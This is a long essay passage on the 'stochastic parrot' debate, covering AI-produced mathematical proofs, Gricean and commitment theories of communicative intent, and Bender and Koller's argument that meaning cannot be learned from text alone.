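Mathematics is a cleaner test than fiction because a proof is either valid or not, and specialists know which problems are open and quickly notice copies. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, showed that the model had found solutions already in print (Live in the Future, 2026). The situation was very different a year later.

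On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move every vector in a space in a linear way. An operator on the plane that doubles horizontal distances and triples vertical ones maps the horizontal line onto itself, so that line is an invariant subspace. Every operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or more has one. For decades mathematicians had asked whether the same is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, provided the operator never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. Claude's paper constructs such an operator whose only invariant subspaces are the two that every operator has, the zero vector and the entire space.

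A model copying from earlier work on Hilbert spaces could easily have given the opposite answer, that an invariant subspace always exists. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an account on a Spanish mathematics blog, describes two attempts to prove this. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 and withdrew it when a gap turned up. Per Enflo posted a paper with the same conclusion in 2023, but other mathematicians never accepted it. Enflo and Charles Read had shown in the 1980s that the answer is no in the broader class of Banach spaces, so a model could have guessed "no" from the literature, but it could not have found a valid proof for Hilbert spaces there because nobody had written one.

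According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude had help from an OpenAI result of the previous month, whose construction it read on November 5 while working on the problem. OpenAI's result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator T if every operator that commutes with T, including T itself, maps the subspace into itself. Both constructions build an infinite-dimensional operator out of finite blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with T. Copying it exactly would have failed for the harder problem, because the range of any such projection P is an invariant subspace. T sends each vector Px in that range to T(Px) = P(Tx), which is also in the range. Claude's version drops the projections and links copies of each block through small perturbations. The proof dates from November 14.

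The paper came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the ones before. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently re-ran that version's 3,753 lines. Three separate proof checkers accepted the proof, and the audit confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not the easier Banach case. The proof's validity rules out copying, because the original would also have been valid and the problem would not have been open.

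The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on October 6, passes the same two tests. The conjecture states, roughly, that for certain problems with many simultaneous constraints, even a poor approximate solution is extremely hard to find. It was still open in September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that when Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, got a text message that month asking whether he was close to settling it, he thought it was a joke. The proof has a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of encoding information so that a few random checks can test it, and this one was neither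 of the two she named as familiar.

Moshkovitz also called the paper horribly written, with a good deal of name-dropping and citations that were often irrelevant. The paper is hard to describe with a single word like "parroting", because the model's poor reproduction of the conventions of a mathematics paper looks like imitation, but the argument has no known source.

Recombination can also lead to a new result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI explains that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Those tools were already in the literature, but no published work had used them to refute this conjecture. Mathematicians also apply known tools to other problems, and their results count as new.

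### What the word "remix" excludes

Bender's answer to such evidence is that "stochastic" already allows for remixing, since a system that recombines old sentences at random should be expected to produce new ones. This is a good reply to a critic who thinks "stochastic parrot" means "copying machine", and it means that low rates of memorisation do not count against her view. Whether it also explains the proofs depends on how broadly one defines remixing.

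In the loosest sense, a remix is any arrangement of elements found in the training data. GPT-3's vocabulary allows roughly 10^4,699 texts of a thousand tokens, including almost anything of that length that a person could type. All of them are remixes in this sense, even original human essays, so the term cannot distinguish a model's writing from a novelist's.

On a stricter reading, the model joins multi-word fragments according to which ones tend to go together, and does so "haphazardly", the word used in the 2021 passage. Text made this way should be plausible from phrase to phrase but fail to meet any requirement that spans the whole text, unless some source already met it. GPT-2's stories often failed in this way. A long proof has to meet such a requirement, because Lean rejects it if any step is invalid, and a step's validity doesn't depend on how common its phrasing is. On this reading,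 the mathematics that models produced in autumn 2026 refutes the description, at least for those models.

A defender could answer that the stitching is haphazard but something else selects the results, since even a poor generator will eventually produce a proof given enough attempts and a proof checker. This is unlikely given how little computation OpenAI's results took. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the 372 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. An agent can try and discard many ideas in three hours, but randomly assembling fragments would take vastly more attempts. The agent must therefore have had good ideas to begin with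 or been good at recognising bad ones.

Bender might instead mean the word to describe the process and place no limit on the output. The process is the same whether it produces a limerick or a theorem, so no output could refute or support that description. Someone who uses the word this way cannot cite a recited novel as evidence that models are parrots and then dismiss the proofs as irrelevant. That leaves only the part of the original claim that says "without any reference to meaning", and counting n-grams cannot settle whether that is true.

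None of this evidence bears directly on communicative intent. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP searched through equations by fixed rules, and hardly anyone would suppose that it was trying to tell mathematicians something. In the case of the invariant subspace paper, researchers at Anthropic read and confirmed the argument, worked with Claude on the wording and posted the paper for others to read. They would have intended to communicate whether or not Claude did. Copying doesn't settle the question of intent either, as with the wedding vows.

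## What communicative intent requires

Whether Claude meant anything by its proof depends on what it takes to mean something by one's words. Most philosophers start from the account Grice (1957) developed in *Meaning* through a series of counterexamples.

### Grice's three intentions

Grice first sets aside natural meaning, as in the case of spots that mean measles. The spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken, because the conductor meant that by them.

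Intending to change someone's beliefs is not enough for meaning in this sense. In Grice's example, a man leaves another person's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He isn't telling the detective anything, because he hides what he is doing. So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention, but even this is not enough. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wanting her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants her to believe it. He has openly let her know that John is dead, but he hasn't told her, because she can see the head for herself.

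Grice therefore adds that recognition of the intention must help produce the effect. He compares showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X with showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would persuade him only if he thought whoever drew it meant to inform him and wasn't just doodling.

Suppose the tenant with the broken heating texts her landlord, "Can you send somebody?" On Grice's analysis, she has made a request if she intends:

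- that the landlord send someone to repair the heating;
- that he recognise that she intends this;
- that his recognising it be part of his reason for doing it.

If a tenant asks her landlord, "Can you fix the heating?", she is literally asking only about his abilities, but "Yes, I can" would be a useless answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* makes the same point about asking a dinner guest to pass the salt. The question is a request only if the speaker intends the guest to take it as one, and the guest must be able to recognize that intention. If the tenant kept her coat on during the landlord's visit, hoping he would notice the cold, she would want the repair without having asked for it.

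The effect also has to be something the audience can have a reason for. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that the grunter wants him to blush. The grunt means nothing, because recognising the intention causes the blush without giving him a reason for it. The speaker doesn't need a conscious plan, and Grice declines to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Listeners normally presume that speakers intend what their words usually convey, and readers easily presume the same of a chatbot.

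In 1968 Grice revised his account of the effect that a speaker intends. A speaker making a statement intends the audience to think that the speaker believes it, and a speaker making a request intends the audience to form an intention to act. The revision may help with an objection about a mathematics teacher who proves a theorem in class. She wants her pupils to believe the theorem because of the proof. Like the photograph, the proof gives them a reason for belief regardless of her intentions, so on the 1957 account she does not mean the theorem. The same would apply to any valid proof, whether a person or Claude wrote it. On the revised account, she can still mean the theorem by intending her pupils to think that she believes it.

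Another objection is that speakers and listeners hardly ever reason in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* imagines demigods who program creatures so that each sentence reliably produces the right belief in its hearers. The programming would explain everything the creatures said, apparently leaving nothing for their intentions to explain. Grice answered that his analysis describes an ideal that real speakers rarely reach. The encyclopedia adds that the analysis still explains speech if people reliably say what they would have said after thinking it through. This makes the account realistic for people, but it also seems to make it easier for a machine to qualify as having communicative intent, since reliable behaviour can replace explicit reasoning.

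### Convention, cooperation and commitment

John Searle's theory of speech acts, such as promising and ordering, adds social rules to the intentions Grice required. These rules make the acts possible, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible. Harris and McKinney's *Speech-Act Theory* lists among Searle's conditions for a proper promise that the hearer wants the thing done, that it isn't obvious the speaker would do it anyway, and that the speaker intends both to do it and to come under an obligation. The speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise all this through the conventional meaning of the words. So a system without communicative intentions could not make a promise on Searle's account either. Searle allows some exceptions to the need for rules, such as a dog asking to go out. T. M. Scanlon went further, arguing that two hunters who share no language or customs could still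 make each other a promise.

The psychologist Herbert Clark, in *Using Language* (1996), treats conversation as a joint activity, like a waltz. The tenant's request is only her part. The landlord has to take it up, and both have to establish that he has understood it well enough for the purpose. On Clark's view, a speaker therefore has to keep track of a particular partner and repair misunderstandings as they arise.

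Other theories start from commitment. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, describes the linguist Bart Geurts's view that to perform a speech act is to undertake a social commitment. Someone who asserts that the boiler is broken, unlike someone who merely guesses, has to answer the challenge "How do you know?" or withdraw the statement. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and those who deal with it can sanction it. Harris defends the older view that intentions come first, whose defenders can explain commitments as a result of communicating.

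Intention and commitment usually go together in human speech. Someone who says "I'll feed the cat" expresses an intention and takes on a commitment at once. When a machine produces the words, one can be present without the other, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) is ambiguous between the two. Its main passage resembles Grice's account, since it discusses intent and the reader's state of mind. But the test in its footnote, whether anyone is accountable for the truth of the output, fits the commitment theories. A company could pass that test by standing behind its chatbot's answers without giving the chatbot an intention.

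### From weak conditions to strong ones

Grice said that he did not hope to solve any philosophical puzzles about intending. Disputes about machines often depend on those puzzles, and writers have proposed conditions for communicative intent that range from very weak to very strong.

The weakest requirement for communicative intent is that the speaker chooses words because they serve a goal. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that people happily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, require that the goal be to express a particular proposition, whereas chatbot training rewards a reply for how well it suits the conversation. They also draw on theories in which an intention is a commitment that closes off other options. For example, someone who intends to catch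 the 9.14 train stops considering later ones. A system that recalculates the best option at every step might have goals but not intentions in this sense.

Grice's analysis also seems to require a model of the audience, since a speaker can't intend the landlord to recognise a request without some idea of what he will infer. Psychologists call the ability to represent other people's beliefs and intentions theory of mind. Clark's account requires such a model too, which speakers must update as the conversation goes on.

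A stronger condition is that the speaker has goals of its own. Searle held that people talk about the intentions of tools only metaphorically, because tools are extensions of their users' purposes. Almotahari (2025) goes further in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, saying that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to. This describes an ideal form of communication. It can't be a condition for communicative intent as such, because a con artist intends to communicate with the victim but doesn't care about getting things right for them.

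Self-representation can mean several things. On Grice's account, a speaker intends the audience to recognise the speaker's intention, and so must somehow represent that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a different form, in which speakers implicitly represent themselves as members of a community and intend to use words as that community does. They find this a plausible condition for referring to things, but reject the idea that speakers must think about it explicitly, because children refer to things without doing so.

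Consciousness is the strongest condition on the scale. Searle argued in 1992 that a mental state can be an intention only if it could in principle become conscious. Grice's remark about plans does not contradict this, since a person can speak without a conscious plan and still be conscious. Mandelkern and Linzen mention consciousness, theory of mind, self-representation and intrinsic goals as conditions that a sceptic might impose, but do not say which are right. They warn against setting a standard for language models that ordinary speakers, such as children, would fail.

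### Six hard cases

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) discusses a version of this ant that traces out a sentence, alongside a trained parrot. The table applies each condition to these two cases and four others, with commitment in the last column.

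| Case | Words or marks serve a goal | Model of the audience | Own goals | Self-representation | Consciousness | Who is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot saying "Fire!" for a biscuit | As a sound only | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Nobody |
| Ant | No | No | Simple ones | Probably not | Unclear | Nobody |
| Recorded station announcement | Yes, by fixed rules | No | No | No | No | The railway company |
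| Spokesperson reading a script | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The employer |
| Two-year-old asking for juice | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Some | Yes | The child, in part |
| Sleep-talker saying "Shut the door" | No | Not in use | Yes | Not in use | Not fully | Nobody |

The parrot probably meets some of the most demanding conditions but fails Grice's test. It wants the biscuit and probably has experiences, but it does not intend anyone to believe that there is a fire. Consciousness and goals of one's own are therefore not sufficient for communicative intent, whether or not they are necessary. The ant fails a more basic condition, because it was only walking and the line served no goal.

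The announcement meets only the weakest condition, since the program selects "Leeds" because the train is going to Leeds. Tracing an intention back to the staff who set up the program is difficult. Grice was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody meant this by the change. He still thought the case involved "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions".

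Young children are a problem for Grice's own account. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, set out three claims, first combined by Richard Breheny, that can't all be true: verbal communication requires theory of mind, children under four do not yet have it, and children under four communicate verbally. From 2005 many psychologists gave up the second claim, after studies of where infants look suggested that infants track other people's beliefs. But other laboratories then failed to replicate most of those results, so in 2019 the question was open again. Rakoczy and Behne prefer to weaken the first claim, so that children enter a practice of shared commitments first and learn to reason about minds partly through talking. In a doctoral thesis, Scarafone compares this to learning to play a game before knowing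 its rules. But commitment theories also have difficulty with children and animals if they use social norms to explain beliefs and intentions as well as speech. Many accounts of language learning assume that a child already has beliefs about what other people intend.

The spokesperson meets every condition on the scale but may not believe the script. Grice's 1968 account would require her to intend the audience to think she believes it, but the audience usually cares only about what her employer believes. The account works better if the employer counts as the speaker. Commitment theories explain the case more easily, because the statement commits the employer whatever the spokesperson believes.

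The sleep-talker also meets every condition when awake. During sleep, those abilities have no link to the words spoken, unless the sleeper is addressing somebody in a dream. An intention also has a particular audience. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child at school but sends it to a nurse. The doctor intended to communicate, but not with the nurse. So showing that a language model has the abilities that communication requires would not be enough. Those abilities must also have produced the answer in question, and the model must have intended that answer for its actual reader.

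### Who the speaker would be

Suppose the tenant now writes to the landlord's chatbot, which replies, "An engineer will visit on Tuesday." The reply has at least four possible speakers, and the case for attributing an intention differs for each.

*A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes a chat as a joint exercise in writing dialogue, in which the model produces lines for a character and does not respond "on its own behalf". On this account, the network that computes the probabilities of the words is not the speaker. The developers made the same assistant confident, insecure, kindly or arrogant through small changes to the prompt.

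The character is a better candidate if the speaker must have a stable manner and aims. Post-training gives a chatbot a default character, usually a helpful assistant, but the same network can produce others. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 model to act as a judge and then asked who it was. It introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI playing a role. It answered "I am the gavel" when they adjusted its internal activity to move it away from the assistant character.

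Philosophers disagree about whether a character can have intentions. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss illusionism, their name for the view that characters exist only in the user's imagination. Jonathan Birch defends this view by arguing that several models may take turns producing one conversation, which leaves no single thing to be the character. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers instead identifies the interlocutor with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it. On this view, two tenants chatting with the same model at the same time are talking to two different entities.

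The third candidate is the landlord's company, which would be speaking through the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI to make assertions by proxy. But the company did not write this sentence and may not know that the chatbot has promised a visit. Stone and Stojnić argue that this separates chatbots from form letters, whose designers worked out in advance what the words would express. Intending the chatbot to give accurate answers is not the same as intending to tell this tenant that an engineer will come on Tuesday. The general intention may still be enough to commit the company to the visit, depending on the rules about who is responsible for a chatbot's words.

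The user is unlikely to be the speaker here, because she is the tenant being informed. If she had instead asked a chatbot to write her complaint, then read it, agreed with it and sent it, she would mean what it said, whatever part the network played in drafting it.

There may also be no speaker. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe from which people can still learn, as they do from fiction. *Chatting with Bots* proposes placing chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion.

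### Having an intention and representing one

A system can represent an intention without having it, just as a detective can work out that a suspect intends to flee the country without sharing that intention. Representing people's intentions is useful for a language model because what people write depends on what they are trying to do. Kwon (2026) reports in *They Infer What You Meant* that models' internal activity reveals whether the sender of a message wants recognition or criticism, even where the reply ignores that wish. This shows that the models represent the user's intention, but not that they have intentions of their own.

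The distinction between having an intention and representing one is harder to draw when the represented intention shapes the words. To write Iago, Shakespeare had to represent Iago's intention to make Othello jealous, and that representation guided his choice of words. Shakespeare did not thereby intend to make anyone jealous, and his own intentions concerned the theatre audience. The two sets of intentions are easy to tell apart because Othello and the audience are different people. But when a chatbot's character tells a tenant that an engineer is coming, the character is addressing the person who reads the message. A representation of the character's intention to inform her could then function much like an intention to inform her, as long as it kept guiding the conversation. If she replied with the wrong day, a system with that intention would correct her, because its goal would be for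 her to know the right one. A system that only continued the dialogue plausibly might also correct her, since helpful assistants usually do, so a single correction would not distinguish the two. There would be better evidence of an intention to inform her if the system kept trying in unfamiliar situations, changed its wording to suit what she had misunderstood, and stopped once she understood.

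## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

To correct a tenant who has misunderstood a message, a system must first work out what her reply means. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that no system can learn to do this from text alone, however large its training corpus. The parrot passage of 2021 relies on this argument. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the argument grew out of a long dispute on Twitter in 2018, and the paper won an award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

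### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents that people can use them to convey. The relation contains every pair (e, i) in which the expression e can convey the intent i. "Can you send somebody?" belongs to several pairs, because a speaker can use it to request a repair or to ask whether anyone is free. Understanding an expression means working out which intent the speaker is using it to convey.

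Conventional meaning helps the listener work out the speaker's intent. Bender and Koller represent it as another relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions (E) with the meanings they keep across all contexts (S). A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener recovers that meaning, then infers the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. In an example Bender and Koller take from Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to infer that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

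Both relations lead outside language. An intent may concern a window, a bank account or an imagined world. A conventional meaning needs an interpretation, such as a way to check whether a sentence is true of some model of the world. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
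3. A system cannot learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.

Bender and Koller argue that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. They compare the problem to learning Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Each definition contains only more characters that the learner cannot read.

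### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and may be interchangeable. But it has never seen the things A and B write about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

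The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social and a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how the building went. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it remembers that B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied only because she reads a meaning into the reply.

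Finally, a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller write that the octopus would fail the Turing test at this point if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed the deception. In that test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

The octopus story makes the conclusion more persuasive than the argument does, because the octopus has only overheard two people. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) instead imagine it connected to a transatlantic internet cable, reading the world's web traffic for twenty years. They ask whether expecting a fairly creative answer about sticks and bears would still be so unrealistic. Bender and Koller reply to such objections that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have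 to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But memorising is not the only alternative to understanding in their sense, since a short procedure for addition gives the right answer to infinitely many sums.

### Is the conclusion true by definition?

In the blog post *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, SE Gyges calls the argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone circular. If meaning by definition involves something outside language, and the training data are all language, then the premises already contain the conclusion and no observation could refute it.

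This overlooks the third premise. The definition connects words to something else, but it does not rule out learning about that thing from the words. The mileage chart in an old road atlas contains only numbers, yet anyone who treats them as distances can reconstruct a map of the towns, though not which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. The map does not show where on Earth the towns are, but it gives correct information about them. How far language resembles such a chart is a factual question that Bender and Koller's definition leaves open.

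Some translation programs learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller also grant that if these programs became as accurate as ones that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But in the next sentence they suggest that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. Gyges's complaint fits this suggestion better than it fits the definition, because a theory that can reclassify any success in this way is hard to test.

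Other theories of meaning do not include the first premise. On a distributional account, a word's meaning consists at least partly in the contexts where it occurs, and a training corpus records those contexts. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, defended a view of this kind to Weil (2023) in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, calling the theory that words get their meaning from things in the world "a narrow position". On an inferential account, knowing what "kettle" means is knowing what follows from sentences that contain it, for example that a kettle that has just boiled is hot. Mandelkern and Linzen see no obstacle in principle to a language model learning such connections between words.

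Bender and Koller answer that the slogan "meaning is use" refers to people using language with each other in the world, not to the distribution of words in a corpus. They are right that the distributional account leaves something out, since a description of every context in which "coconut" occurs would not by itself enable anyone to fetch a coconut. But the distributional account also settles the dispute by definition, in the opposite direction. If meaning is distribution, language models learn meaning because their training fits them to distributions.

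Sahlgren and Carlsson avoid the problem by treating understanding as several abilities. They imagine someone carrying heavy boxes towards a closed door and calling out "Door!" A bystander might know how to use the word in a sentence, be able to point to the door, realise that the person wants help, or actually open it. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. A bystander who takes the boxes instead has misread the request but has still met the need. The example also shows that intents are less clearly defined than the notation (e, i) suggests. Sahlgren and Carlsson ask whether an intent belongs to a word, a sentence or an entire novel, and whether speakers always know their own intents.

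A narrower version of Bender and Koller's question remains after this criticism. People call several abilities understanding, and some of them obviously require a body or a camera. The dispute is about how much of the rest a system can learn from text alone.

### Text that contains both sides of the relation

Some text is about other text or symbols, and in these cases the second premise looks false. Gyges gives the examples of translation, literary criticism, legal interpretation and mathematical proof. A lawyer who explains a clause in a lease is writing about words, and a corpus may well contain both the explanation and the clause.

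Bender and Koller give a sharper example from programming. They take the meaning of a Java program to be a function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and must say what a new program will output. The training data lack what the task requires, so they call the test ridiculous, as they intend it to be.

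But colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, lines that state what a piece of code should return for a given input, such as "assert add(3, 5) == 8". Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This restriction seems unnecessary. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to "8" at that point, whether or not anyone has identified the line as a test. Predicting such lines well across millions of programs requires some way of calculating what programs do.

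A similar reply works less well for the word "coconut", because a recipe pairs it only with other words, such as "grate" and "milk", and not with an actual coconut.

### Reference through a community

Words have a history even in text that contains nothing else, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history can connect a word to a thing without the speaker having experienced that thing. In their example, a logic student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly says that he, rather than Kurt Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano. He refers to Peano even though the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to Peano.

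Hilary Putnam made the same point about ordinary words with the example of elms and beeches. Many people cannot tell the two trees apart, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" must still refer to beeches. Bender and Koller count it against the octopus that it could not pick out the referent of a word, but many competent English speakers could not pick out an elm.

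Mandelkern and Linzen point out that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a model's words refer to things, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. Luke's word, for example, refers to Peano even though Luke has learnt next to nothing about him. So reference through a community may bear on whether a model's sentences mean anything, but it does not show that the model has learnt what they mean.

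A thought experiment by Mandelkern and Linzen weakens the assumption that a learner needs direct contact with things. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only link to the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he had learnt some English. A sceptic can reply that Izzy has a human brain, along with needs and feelings that he can connect with words such as "want" and "out", and that a language model may have nothing comparable. This objection differs from Bender and Koller's argument, which is about the data rather than the learner.

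In another of Putnam's thought experiments, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have written identical texts, so no learner could have told from those texts whether "water" referred to H₂O or XYZ. But the people themselves could not have told either, even though they drank the liquid every day. If this uncertainty prevented a learner from knowing what "water" means, nobody before modern chemistry would have known.

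### Matching words to pictures

Bender and Koller describe a test that researchers have since come close to running. A system learns from a large body of English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting them. It then sees a photograph and must answer a question such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller say it would have no way to answer, because for a system with no signal of what speakers intend, English sentences do not include "any information about what language-external entities the speaker might be referring to".

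The mileage chart suggests why this might be wrong. Suppose a language model represents three words at certain distances from each other, and an image model that has never processed a word has sorted photographs into three piles. The numbers are invented.

| Words | Distance | Piles of photographs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | B and C | 1 |
| dog and aeroplane | 4 | A and B | 4 |
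| cat and aeroplane | 5 | A and C | 5 |

Pile A is far from both others, so it must be the aeroplanes. Pile C is slightly further from A than B is, so C is the cats and B is the dogs. The distances identify all three piles without anyone labelling a photograph. If cats and dogs had been equally far from aeroplanes, the distances alone would not have distinguished them.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did this with real models. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten category names with ten groups of images, and they looked for the one that best preserved the distances. When they used labels only to group the images, the best image model matched 80% of the names correctly on one standard set of photographs and 100% on another. In a harder version, a program grouped the images without labels, and the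 best combination of models gave 51.1% of the images the right name, against 10% by chance.

This result contradicts the word "any" in Bender and Koller's sentence, though it falls well short of showing that a model could count jumping dogs. The researchers supplied the ten names and assumed that each had exactly one matching group. Their text models had also received extra training on pairs of related sentences, which goes beyond just predicting strings. Accuracy fell with more categories, and Schnaus and colleagues got good matches on sets of up to about forty only by choosing categories on which the two models already agreed. They consider a match very unlikely for abstract concepts such as freedom of speech, which hardly appear in pictures.

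Gyges makes a much bolder argument from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models grow, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. Gyges argues that this convergence would be inexplicable if a text model had learnt only surface patterns.

The evidence for convergence has become weaker since then. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, found each item's ten nearest neighbours according to an image model and according to a language model, and measured the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got a score of 0.135 with this method, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. But with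 15 million items to choose from, the score fell to 0.008. With so many items, the two models can pick different but equally reasonable neighbours, such as a car photographed from the same angle for the image model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Agreement with image models had also risen as language models improved, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

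Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Several common measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions to see what scores arose by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but models still matched in which items they placed near each other. Koepke and colleagues think this remaining match is coarse, because among only 1,024 items even the nearest neighbours are often not very similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures in Gröger and colleagues' comparison differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

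The remaining agreement between language models and image models is about broad categories. A language model that has never processed an image groups cats with dogs and apart from aeroplanes, as an image model does. This shows that text carries information about how the world is organised, but not that text could replace looking. Bender and Koller had already conceded that a network can pick up similarity of meaning from text, which they called "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". They did not foresee that the pattern of similarities could help to identify the things the words refer to.

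### From effects to causes

Sahlgren and Carlsson mainly object to the inference. What people mean affects what they write, since otherwise nobody could communicate, so a system that learns from the writing can learn those effects. Bender and Koller agree that whatever the octopus learnt reflects A and B's intents, but they deny that learning the effects amounts to learning the meaning.

In principle both could be right, because different causes can have the same effects, as on Twin Earth. But training favors representing causes where this improves a model's predictions. When the tenant writes "It be cutting out at night," what she writes next depends on whether the heating is working, what she has already tried and what she wants the landlord to do. A model that tracks these things will predict her next message better than one that tracks only which words tend to follow "night". Training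 may not produce such a model, though, because a shortcut may work well enough. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, an earlier Google model, in which impressive scores turned out to depend on superficial cues. On one test of reasoning, BERT's accuracy fell to chance when researchers added examples that removed those cues.

So the argument cannot show in advance that a text-trained system will fail to learn what people mean. Finding out how far a particular system succeeds requires testing it, and Bender and Koller were more specific about this than most critics of language models.

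### How the predictions fared

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 to continue the words "Three plus five equals". Its answers included "seven" and "six". One continuation gave no number and turned into a conversation about how a relationship had begun. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

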